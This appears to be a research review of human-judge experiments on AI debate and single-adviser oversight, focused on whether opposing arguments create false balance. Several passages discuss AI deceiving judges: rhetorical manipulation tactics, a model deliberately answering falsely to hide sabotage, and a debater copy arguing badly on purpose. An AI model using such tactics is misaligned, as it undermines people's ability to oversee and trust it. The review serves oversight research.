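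Jurors usually have to take an expert's word for what a study did. Judges should have less reason to doubt everything in debates like those run by Michael and colleagues, where both debaters worked from the same story and a judge who distrusted them could still trust their verified quotations. Debates between AI systems about their own research might be more like trials in this respect.

**Cross-examination.** A judge learns little from a critic's attack if the critic would have attacked a sound argument just as readily. Kovera and colleagues found that 95% of lawyers in one experiment would have tried to exclude an expert's testimony, and that they challenged the validity of a sound study as often as that of flawed ones. A debater with an assigned side will do the same. The judge therefore has to check whether the criticism is right, and AI debaters might help her with this more than lawyers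 do because they could understand the research better. In many debates the judge can also ask her own questions, which the mock jurors in these experiments did not do.

The judge's instructions had no effect on verdicts in the hair comparison trial, but a warning about false balance helped somewhat in Schmid's later experiments. A developer can also remind the judge of an AI debate that the sides were assigned at random. Researchers could test the equivalent in a mock trial by telling half the jurors that the court required an opposing expert in every case, and checking whether this reduces their general doubt.

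## Human judges of AI debates with one true and one false side

Mock jurors who heard two experts disagree often came to doubt both. Judges of AI debates have sometimes done much better. When they could check quotations from a text they had not read, they chose the true answer more than 80% of the time, though often with less confidence than their accuracy justified. This underconfidence is the closest result to false balance in these experiments. Most of the judges' wrong verdicts seem to have other causes.

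### Short debates and long ones

The first tests with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to argue for the correct answer to a question about it and for an incorrect one. Judges who had not read the full text then chose between the answers, and the arguments did not make their choices more accurate. Since neither side could reply to the other, the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges still did about equally well with and without the arguments.

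These results don't point to false balance. Judges did about as well with the arguments as without them, which is what should happen when they can't assess either argument. If giving the false answer equal space had drawn judges away from what they had already worked out, they would have done worse with the arguments.

The debates run by Michael and colleagues were longer, and both debaters could quote from the hidden story. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies with a human adviser. The top half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time, and the best two made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 quoted the story less than half as much as people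 did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate had an advantage with AI debaters too. A newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each speech and picked the one it rated most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds and at most 900 words, and software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly. Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their verdicts well. These judges were right 88% of the time in debates, 78% in consultancies, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In some debates the judge could also question the debaters after each round, but this made no difference to accuracy.

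### Judges who were right more often than they thought

Khan and colleagues' judges showed one sign of compression, since they were right more often than their confidence implied. They stated a confidence between 5% and 95%. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Because 88% of all verdicts were right, the rest must have been right about 77% of the time (0.65 × 0.94 + 0.35 × 0.77 ≈ 0.88), even though the judges had less than 75% confidence in each of them, and presumably much less in many.

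In debates between people, Michael and colleagues found that judges were underconfident when their credence was below 90% and overconfident above that. Even when they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. The evidence of underconfidence is a little weaker here, because it includes credences that judges gave partway through a debate, and only the final credence counted towards their score. A developer could not correct these judges by moving every credence further from 50%, since the highest ones were already too high.

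False balance could explain why judges tended to be overconfident in consultancy but underconfident in debate at confidence levels below 90%, but so could a change in accuracy. The same pool of judges took part in both formats, and adding an opponent also changed how often they were right. In consultancy, a dishonest human adviser fooled the judge 40% of the time. If judges felt about equally sure in both formats, they would look overconfident with a single adviser and underconfident in debate, even without giving the weaker side credit for having equal space.

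Another explanation doesn't depend on having two speakers. In the card experiments by Augenblick and colleagues, people gave too little weight to strong evidence and too much to weak evidence. A verified quotation that settles a question is strong evidence, so judges might underuse it whoever presented it. The judges in Khan and colleagues' test also received no feedback after their initial training, so they had little chance to learn how reliable their verdicts were.

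Whatever caused it, underconfidence doesn't change which answer a judge favours, so the wrong verdicts need a separate explanation.

### What went wrong in the debates judges lost

Michael and colleagues tagged the roughly two dozen debates between people in which the judge chose the wrong answer with one or more causes each. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. Khan and colleagues also found that the most common problem was a weak case for the correct answer, usually because the debater had chosen quotations badly. A judge who hears a weak case for the truth may be reasonable to doubt it. She hasn't seen the important evidence, so better debaters would help more than a better judge.

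Judges were at fault in many of the other cases. In 38% of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater played on a mistaken intuition. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. This makes the debate resemble a balanced newspaper article, with two statements and no replies. An easy fix would be to require a second round.

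Missing an argument is different from hearing it and giving the opposing argument equal credit. At most, compression left some of these judges close enough to 50% for a poor argument to sway them, and the list of causes can't show how often that happened.

### Why false balance hardly affects accuracy in these experiments

The two answers in these debates are equally likely to be true, so judges should start at 50%. Michael and colleagues' judges mostly did, with 91% of their opening credences between 45% and 55%. If such a judge later gives both sides equal credit, she returns to a credence that was correct before the debate. She learns nothing from the debate, but she is no worse off than if she had never read it.

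A newspaper reader can lose more, because she may have had good reasons for her opinion before she saw the article. Suppose a judge has sound reasons to give answer A a credence of 80%, and then reads a debate that tells her nothing new. She should stay at 80%. If two equally long cases persuade her that the question is open, she drops to 50%. If she then guesses, she will be right half the time instead of four times in five. Another judge who makes the same mistake after starting at 50% loses nothing. (The figures are invented.)

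To detect this mistake, an experiment needs judges who start with justified opinions, and it needs both questions on which the evidence is close and questions on which it is lopsided. Koehler included both united and divided panels of economists, so he could show that comments blurred the difference between them. Michael and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. This gave the experimenters a reliable answer key but no closely balanced questions for comparison.

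### Judges who already had an opinion

Two experiments published in October 2026 tell us more about judges who go wrong. In one of them, Carro and colleagues asked people for their opinions before showing them a debate. They recruited participants online and kept 507 responses across five conditions. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology. (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by contrast, used claims about COVID-19, on which people are likely to have firmer views.)

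Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic. Here, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and dropped it as unviable. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and chose between the specific statements again.

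These debaters had no hidden text to quote, and participants could not look anything up. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest debater argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 in the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, which makes this contrast less decisive. The two groups ended only nine points apart, which could easily be chance in samples this small. The debate group's final accuracy is also not far above guessing, since 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

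Changes of mind are more informative than these averages because they show whether reading the false side drew people away from correct answers. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before a discussion, so their answers are relevant too. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper's appendix.

| What participants read | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
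|---|---|---|
| Debate, main group | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 7 of 66 (11%) | 21 of 61 (34%) |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 14 of 53 (26%) | 18 of 52 (35%) |
| All three debate groups | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

After a debate, people who began wrong were about twice as likely to change their answer as people who began right. If they had been guessing again, the two rates would have been similar, as they were after consultancy. The third group's 26% is a reason not to rely too heavily on the main group's 4 in 38, because all three groups had done the same thing up to that point.

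Most people who began with the wrong specific answer kept it. In the main group, their general beliefs made little difference to whether they switched to the right one. Of those who started wrong, 6 of the 18 with a true general belief switched (33%), as did 13 of the 36 with a false one (36%). Accuracy rose much more among people with false general beliefs, from 20% to 44%, mainly because more of them had started with the wrong specific answer.

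The judges most relevant to false balance are those whose general belief was true. That belief made them right more often than not about the specific question, so treating the question as open could have made them less accurate. Across the three debate groups, they gave 117 correct answers out of 181 before the debate and 127 after it. Some may still have given the false side too much credit, but on average the debate helped them more than it hurt them.

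Counting changed answers is a crude measure, since a judge can become much less sure of a correct answer and still keep it. But average confidence in the main group also rose, from 58 to 68. If the 38 people who began right had lost confidence on average, the other 54 would have had to gain an average of more than 16 points. That is possible but unlikely, because confidence rose by 11 points among people whose general belief was true.

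Confidence rose even more after consultancy, from 57 to 73, although accuracy did not improve. Hearing an opponent therefore seems to have limited how confident people became. This was an improvement, because people who had heard only one adviser had no good reason to be so sure, but on the confidence ratings alone it could be mistaken for false balance.

More confident judges were also more likely to be right. Carro and colleagues pooled judges who had read debates and found that 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased this only to 75%. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 85 doesn't exactly mean that a judge expected to be right 85% of the time. Even so, these results don't suggest that the judges were underconfident, as Khan and colleagues' judges were.

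This is the best evidence so far on whether debate draws people away from the truth, but it does not fully test the mistake in the invented example. Carro and colleagues balanced the sample so that about half the participants in each condition had a true general belief. Participants' first answers to the specific questions were right only about half the time, so a judge who discarded her opinion and started again from 50% would usually have lost little.

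### Panels of judges

If some judges stay near the middle while others follow the arguments, combining their answers might make up for the hesitant judges' errors. Carro and colleagues tested this with existing data by sorting 216 people who had read debates into 72 panels of three, with everyone on a panel having read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the highest in the human experiments.

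Weighting by confidence therefore beat a simple majority by only two panels out of 72, which is too few to show that hesitant judges had made the panels less accurate. The rest of the advantage over single judges is about what we would expect from voting alone. If each judge is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). Individual judges in the three debate groups were right 59% of the time after the debate, so a majority of three would be right about 63% of the time.

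If *p* is below one half, the same formula gives a majority a lower chance of being right than a single judge. Panels in which most members began with the false general belief were right only 42% of the time after the debate, or 44% with weighting. A developer who adds more judges with the same mistaken belief will get the wrong answer more often.

Discussion did not make judges more accurate. After reading the debate, 127 of Carro and colleagues' participants talked in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a study by Salerno and colleagues, discussing the case did help mock jurors tell a strong expert from a weak one, at least when a lawyer had exposed the flaws. Carro and colleagues' participants had no such help, and perhaps little new information to share.

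### Rhetoric and speaking order

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied two other reasons why a judge might favour a false answer, namely how a debater presents its case and who speaks first. They had 369 people each judge one AI debate about one of four detective puzzles, which the judges had not read. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had been most inclined to blame. Each debater set out some facts, made its accusation and then answered the other side. Judges earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they chose correctly.

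In most debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's accusation, its rebuttal or both to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They used four methods:

- **Anchoring:** the debater kept returning to the facts it had set out at the start.
- **Verbosity:** it used more words and added another supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** it relied on a flawed form of argument, such as a false choice between two options.
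- **Jargon:** it used legal or technical language that added nothing to the argument.

They applied each method to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used one of these methods, and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The average shift towards the manipulated side was half of that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant alone, but each was based on only about 75 people.

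Ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues tested each rewritten debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. But training would similarly select for tactics that work, so the figure may be a fair guide to what a debater could learn to do.

The manipulation changed verdicts but not overall accuracy. About 51% of judges were right in both manipulated and unmanipulated debates, because the methods helped the true side as readily as the false one. Rhetoric is therefore an alternative to false balance as an explanation of judges' errors. A judge impressed by jargon gives too much credit to the side that uses it, whether or not that side is right, whereas false balance helps the side with weaker support, however it presents its case.

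An even split in verdicts can result from manipulation rather than from judges treating both cases as equally good. With no manipulation, 71% of judges chose the first speaker. When the second speaker used one of the manipulation methods, judges split almost exactly evenly between the two suspects, because the manipulation was strong enough to cancel whatever had favoured the first speaker.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 people who judged one of the four unmanipulated debates, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But the true side always spoke first in two puzzles and always second in the other two, so the gap could instead reflect differences between the puzzles.

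| Puzzle | Side that spoke first | People who were right | AI models that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | True | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | True | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | False | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | False | 29% | 3 of 6 |

The figures for people cover the 242 whose written explanations the researchers analysed, and the figures for AI models cover the unmanipulated debates. People did best on the two puzzles in which the true side spoke first. Even if order had no effect, there would be a one in six chance of this result. The AI models did slightly better on the other two puzzles, which is some evidence that those puzzles were not simply harder, but speaking order may affect the models too. Running each puzzle in both orders would show whether order makes a difference.

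In Khan and colleagues' debates, swapping the positions of the two answers made little difference to human judges. But the debaters wrote their speeches in each round at the same time, so neither could frame the case before the other. Carro and colleagues also used simultaneous speeches and showed them in both orders, so an order effect could not have consistently helped the true side.

If the order effect is real, it is too strong to be false balance. Judges who gave both sides equal credit and then guessed would be right half the time, but when the true side spoke second in unmanipulated debates, judges were right only 32% of the time. Most of them had come to believe that an innocent person was guilty. The same reasoning applies if the puzzles caused the low accuracy instead, because the debaters were accusing the suspects whom readers had found most suspicious.

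The confidence ratings also suggest that the judges were not excessively cautious. Across all the debates, 107 judges rated their confidence 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and fewer than half of them were right. Confident judges were also slightly more likely to have chosen the manipulated side. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, high confidence went with better answers, but a developer can't assume that it always will.

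Warning judges about manipulation may not be enough. In the manipulated debates, 55% of judges said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had seen no manipulation. Only 30% correctly named the side that used manipulation. These judges chose that side less often than other judges did (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate, because that side was the true one about half the time. Judges answered the question about bias after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

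In *The Diamond Necklace*, 29 of the 34 judges who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. The thief wore pointed heels, which leave marks in thick carpet, while the innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. One judge found the case against the colonel more persuasive because of his pockets, in a debate where that side had used the wordier style. In the puzzle about the quarterback, though, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, so a developer could not tell every judge to rely on it.

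Khan and colleagues also selected the speeches on both sides for persuasiveness, and their judges were still right 88% of the time. Those judges had training, long practice and quotations they could trust, while Liu and colleagues' judges had one practice round and a puzzle written to mislead. Rhetoric may matter much less when a judge can check the evidence, but nobody has tested the same manipulations with and without verified quotations.

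## What an opponent adds when a single AI adviser is right or wrong

An AI adviser that is usually right gives a judge a good reason to favour its answer, and an opponent might talk her out of it. False balance could do more harm here than in most debate experiments, because going back to 50% would make this judge less accurate. The evidence so far suggests that an opponent helps a lot when the adviser is wrong and does a smaller amount of harm when it is right. Whether adding an opponent is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how often the adviser is wrong. Based on the figures from one experiment about COVID-19, judges would do equally well with a single adviser or a debate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time.

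### Adding an opposing argument to an AI's answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of false balance in this setting, reported in *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

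Recchia and colleagues tested the model on every question beforehand, then gave each person four questions, exactly three of which the model had answered correctly. They told people that the model was right most of the time but not always.

Before their conversation, half the people also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Neither argument replied to the other, so the pair resembled a balanced news article more than a full debate. Like Koehler's readers, these people saw a case for each side and had some indication of which side the evidence favored.

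People who had read both arguments moved towards the AI's answer by an average of 1.07 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), compared with 1.60 for everyone else. Someone who started at 50% would end up about 74% or 83% confident in the AI's answer, respectively.

A good opponent would reduce people's trust in the AI mainly when it was wrong, while false balance would also reduce their trust when it was right. Recchia and colleagues' averages and regression results imply the approximate figures in this table. The percentages show where someone who started at 50% would end up after each move.

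| Average move towards the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 1.75 (85%) | 1.16 (76%) |
| Arguments for both answers, then conversation | 1.28 (78%) | 0.44 (61%) |

The opposing arguments reduced the move towards right answers by 0.47 and the move towards wrong ones by 0.72. That difference favours having an opponent, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). Each person saw only one question on which the AI was wrong, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

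The clearest effect was therefore a general loss of trust in the AI, much like the doubt that a second expert produced in mock jurors. However, people who had only the conversation trusted the AI too much. If a judge knows only that an adviser is right three times out of four, the judge should have 75% credence in its answer, which is a move of 1.10 in log-odds from even odds. People who had read both arguments moved almost exactly that far on average.

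### Accuracy and confidence

Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve people's accuracy overall. Those who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, and only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than that.

When the AI was wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often than those who had not (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when the AI was right. A small loss is still likely, because the group that read both arguments gave only about 15 more correct answers out of 384 overall. If the p-value came from a simple comparison of percentages, that group must have gained at least 22 correct answers on the questions the AI got wrong. It would then have given about seven fewer correct answers on the 288 questions the AI got right, a loss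 of two or three percentage points.

Recchia and colleagues found the gain on questions the AI got wrong in an exploratory analysis, which they had not specified in advance. They had preregistered predictions that reading both arguments would raise accuracy, raise the probability people gave to the right answer, and help people tell when to trust the AI, but the results supported none of these. The difference in how far people moved has somewhat better support, because it appeared both in an exploratory test and in the models used to test another prediction. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the work, calls the whole experiment preliminary.

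The group that saw both arguments had a worse Brier score than the group that didn't (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better; p = 0.006). Compression would produce this combination of similar accuracy, lower confidence and a worse score. Recchia and colleagues attribute the difference to the second group's greater trust in the AI, which was usually right. They add that the result may not hold for a less reliable AI.

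But these scores are hard to reconcile with the other results. On the usual scale, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so both groups would have done worse than that despite being right about 70% of the time. To score 0.376, the group that was right 73% of the time would need to have been far more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The scores may be on a different scale, such as one that adds the squared errors for both answers and so doubles the usual figure.

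The average moves in the table also suggest the opposite. Someone who started at 50% and moved by those amounts would have a Brier score of about 0.13 with both arguments and 0.16 without them. Both results could be correct, because averages hide differences between people. For example, the arguments might have made some people ignore the AI and left others trusting it as much as before. The scores are the best sign of compression in this experiment, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

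### How people caught the AI's mistakes

Each of the 192 people faced one question that the AI got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. Since people were right on 71% of all questions, they must have been right on about 82% of those the AI got right.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model supported the correct answer after all, because its replies varied from one conversation to the next. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. In six of the remaining 12, the person learned nothing useful, and in four, the person seemed to have entered the opposite answer by mistake.

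People caught many mistakes by noticing that the model contradicted itself. A better model would do this less often, and a deceptive one could avoid it. An opponent may then become more useful, because a judge who can't find contradictions needs someone else to point out what is wrong with the adviser's answer.

Recchia and colleagues' second and larger experiment suggests that people don't easily find the case against an AI's answer for themselves. They paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each, on much the same subjects. For each question, the freelancers saw a reasoned answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

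The research made people more confident in the AI's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. When they found no evidence against the answer, many took that as support for the AI. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

The lists of suggested questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. They made people trust the AI less when it was right but not when it was wrong, although this too was an exploratory result. Legal, medical and Lojban experts thought that only 39% of the questions about the AI's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Encouraging people to be critical is therefore a poor substitute for giving them the opposing case, at least when the questions are this weak.

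Ten other people did the same research without AI help and were right 73% of the time. Two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. This suggests that a good judge may gain little from an adviser of this quality, though ten people are too few to show that the AI was useless.

### One adviser or two on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared single advisers with debates on COVID-19, a subject about which people already had strong opinions. The researchers screened 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that masks or vaccines were ineffective.

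The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. A judge first said whether she thought a claim was true and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. She then went through three rounds with either a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for an assigned answer, or two GPT-4o debaters on opposite sides. She could ask questions in each round but could not look anything up. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. Each format had 448 sessions.

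| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser, mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Single adviser, sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate was ten points ahead overall. The gap was 15 points among mainstream judges and about five among sceptics, but the gap among sceptics was not statistically significant.

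Some of debate's ten-point advantage may, however, come from differences between the two groups of judges. All 68 judges did the single-adviser sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably better at following an argument, though they knew only slightly more at the start (63.2% against 61.4%).

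These judges were right more often than chance before they heard any argument, so false balance could have made them less accurate, but their accuracy rose. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Even among judges with low initial confidence, only 12% of those who began right changed their minds after a debate, compared with 41% after hearing a single adviser.

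An opponent can also give a judge reasons to keep a mistaken belief. Of the judges who began wrong with confidence of at least 70, a third switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42% after hearing a single adviser. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if confident judges used the weaker case to defend what they already thought.

The debates also didn't generally leave judges too cautious. Sceptical judges who were right both before and after a debate gained about 17 points of confidence, compared with 10 points for those who stayed right with a single adviser. Judges were overconfident after both formats, especially when their confidence was above 80. The Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after sessions with a single adviser. Carro and colleagues also found that a single adviser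 made people more confident without making them more accurate.

A Brier score of 0.231 is still poor. The debate judges would have scored about 0.21 if they had given every verdict a confidence of 70%, roughly their average accuracy, so a developer would have done better to use that average and ignore their confidence ratings.

### How reliable a lone adviser has to be

The single adviser in the COVID-19 experiment was right in only about half the sessions, because the researchers assigned its answers. But they reported accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, so we can estimate from their results how a judge would do with a more reliable adviser.

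| The adviser was | The judge's first answer was | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49.3% |

Adding these up, judges ended with the right answer in 183 of the 218 sessions with a correct adviser (84%) and in 86 of the 230 with an incorrect one (37%). If *q* is the share of questions on which the adviser is right, *r* is the judge's accuracy when it is right, and *w* is her accuracy when it is wrong, then

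accuracy = *q*·*r* + (1 − *q*)·*w*

With *r* at 0.84 and *w* at 0.37, this equals debate's 70.1% when *q* is about 0.70. The calculation extrapolates from the published figures and does not appear in the study.

| How often the adviser is right | Judge with a single adviser | Judge of a debate | Someone who always believes the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 70% | 60% |
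| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% | 90% |

A judge who hears a debate instead of a single adviser is about 14 points less accurate when the adviser would have been right and about 33 points more accurate when it would have been wrong. Because the gain is more than twice the loss, debate makes her more accurate overall unless the adviser is right more than about 70% of the time.

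The last column shows that judges also fail to follow good advice. When a single adviser is right more than 70% of the time, a judge who listens to it and makes up her own mind does worse than one who simply believes it. At 90%, she does worse by 11 points.

Much of the 14-point drop in accuracy may have a cause other than false balance. A judge who believed everything an adviser told her would always be right with a correct adviser and never with an incorrect one. These judges agreed with the adviser in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, so much of their success with correct advisers came from a general willingness to agree. That willingness doesn't help in a debate, where there is no single adviser to agree with, so accuracy could fall even if judges weighed both cases perfectly.

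The estimate of 70% has several weaknesses:

- **Small numbers.** Treating every session as independent, the margin of error already runs from about 58% to 83%. The true margin is wider, because the same judges and claims appeared in many sessions. Separate calculations for the two groups give 74% for mainstream judges and 63% for sceptics.
- **Fixed trust.** The calculation assumes that judges would be as easy to convince whatever the adviser's record. People who knew that an adviser was right 90% of the time would probably agree with it more often, which would make the single adviser more useful than the table suggests.
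- **Different mistakes.** GPT-4o argued for false answers because the researchers told it to. An adviser that is sincerely wrong has usually been misled by something plausible, and a judge may find its mistakes harder to spot.
- **Different judges.** The researchers picked the debate judges from the larger group. If ordinary judges would have done worse than 70% in debates, a less reliable adviser would be enough to match them.
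- **One subject.** The figures come from a single set of claims about COVID-19. A subject on which judges can check quotations, or one on which they know nothing, could have a very different break-even point.

Recchia and colleagues' first experiment partly tests the assumptions about trust and mistakes. Participants knew that the AI was usually right, and it made its mistakes itself. They answered correctly about 82% of the time when the AI was right and 38% when it was wrong, close to 84% and 37%. The match may be partly a coincidence, since half of the participants had also read an opposing argument and the questions were quite different. Still, it suggests that these rates are not specific to one experiment.

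### The dispute over the fair comparison

The break-even calculation matters because researchers disagree about what debate should have to beat. Assigning the adviser's answers at random is useful because it produces equal numbers of right and wrong advisers, which lets researchers measure how judges respond to each. But a ten-point win over that adviser doesn't show that debate would beat the same model giving its honest opinion, as in open consultancy.

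In 2026, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser in which any method had beaten open consultancy. They tested two simple methods themselves, and neither beat it. They point out that they did not test debates with several turns, so we can conclude little from their results about the best forms of debate.

Open consultancy also has two versions, which differ in whether the adviser is trained. Recchia and colleagues credit the term to Fabien Roger, who proposed in 2024 that developers also train the adviser. The adviser picks a side and justifies it, an evaluator estimates the probability that the side is correct, and the adviser receives that probability as its reward. Roger argued that without this training, open consultancy is too weak a comparison for debate. Most later tests have omitted the training, including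 those by Recchia and colleagues, who still found the untrained version hard to beat.

Training the adviser could raise or lower the break-even point. Practice at explaining correct answers would make it more convincing when it was right. But training rewards it for being believed, so it might also learn to choose whichever answer is easier to argue for. Its mistakes would then fall mostly on questions where the false answer sounds better, and judges might catch fewer than 37% of them.

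Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) make a different objection in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They argue that the usual debate experiments don't generalise to other methods of supervision, and they propose measuring the agent score difference, which is how much better an AI system scores under a given method by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge. A developer who plans to use the judge's verdicts as rewards would naturally want to know this.

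A rough version of this measure, based on verdicts, gives a different picture of the COVID-19 results. A single adviser persuaded the judge 84% of the time with a true answer and 63% of the time with a false one, so honesty gave it an advantage of 21 percentage points. A debater won 70% of the time with the true answer and 30% with the false one, an advantage of 40 points. On this measure debate is about twice as good, and the comparison doesn't depend on how often the adviser would be right.

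Recchia and colleagues' first experiment supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In the earlier table, people who had only the conversation gave the AI's answer 85% credence when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, a gap of about nine points. With arguments for both answers, the gap was about 17 points. The opposing arguments lowered the AI's reward in both cases, but more when the AI was wrong.

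Accuracy can favour asking a single adviser even when incentives favour a debate. Someone who always believes an adviser with a 90% record will be right 90% of the time, but the adviser gains nothing by being honest with her. A developer who only wants good answers from a model with a reliable record should prefer to ask it directly, while one who wants to train a model, or to find out whether its record can be trusted, has more reason to use a debate.

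Supporters of debate can also reply that the developer doesn't know how reliable a lone adviser is. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes the worry that more capable models will mislead judges with subtle errors and selective evidence. A model could earn an excellent record on questions people can check, yet deceive them on the few that matter most. The break-even figure would then be misleading, because it treats every question as equally important.

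Suppose an adviser answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and deliberately gives false answers to the other five. At the rates from the COVID-19 experiment, a judge would accept about three of the five false answers with the adviser alone and one or two in debates. But on the other 95 questions, her mistakes would rise from about 15 with the adviser alone to about 28 in debates. Using debate for every question is worthwhile in this example only if accepting a deliberate falsehood does at least eight times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

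That is quite possible if the falsehood hides sabotage, but much less likely if it is a wrong answer about masks. A developer could reduce the downside by holding debates only on high-stakes questions. The calculation also assumes that the debater on the true side does its best. If both debaters are copies of a model trying to mislead the judge, the copy defending the truth could argue badly on purpose.

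### Judges who already know what the AI thinks

Choosing debate doesn't necessarily remove the adviser's influence, because the judge often knows or can guess which answer the AI favours. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. Their example is a person deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it shares human values. She already knows the model's answer, and she may be inclined to believe it because the model is so capable at other things or because her employer wants the answer to be yes.

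Such a judge starts well away from 50%, so she can make both kinds of mistake. She may cling to the AI's answer, as the freelancers did after their research, or she may give up a well-founded belief because of a weak opposing case. Recchia and colleagues suggest testing supervision methods on judges who have first seen the AI's answer.

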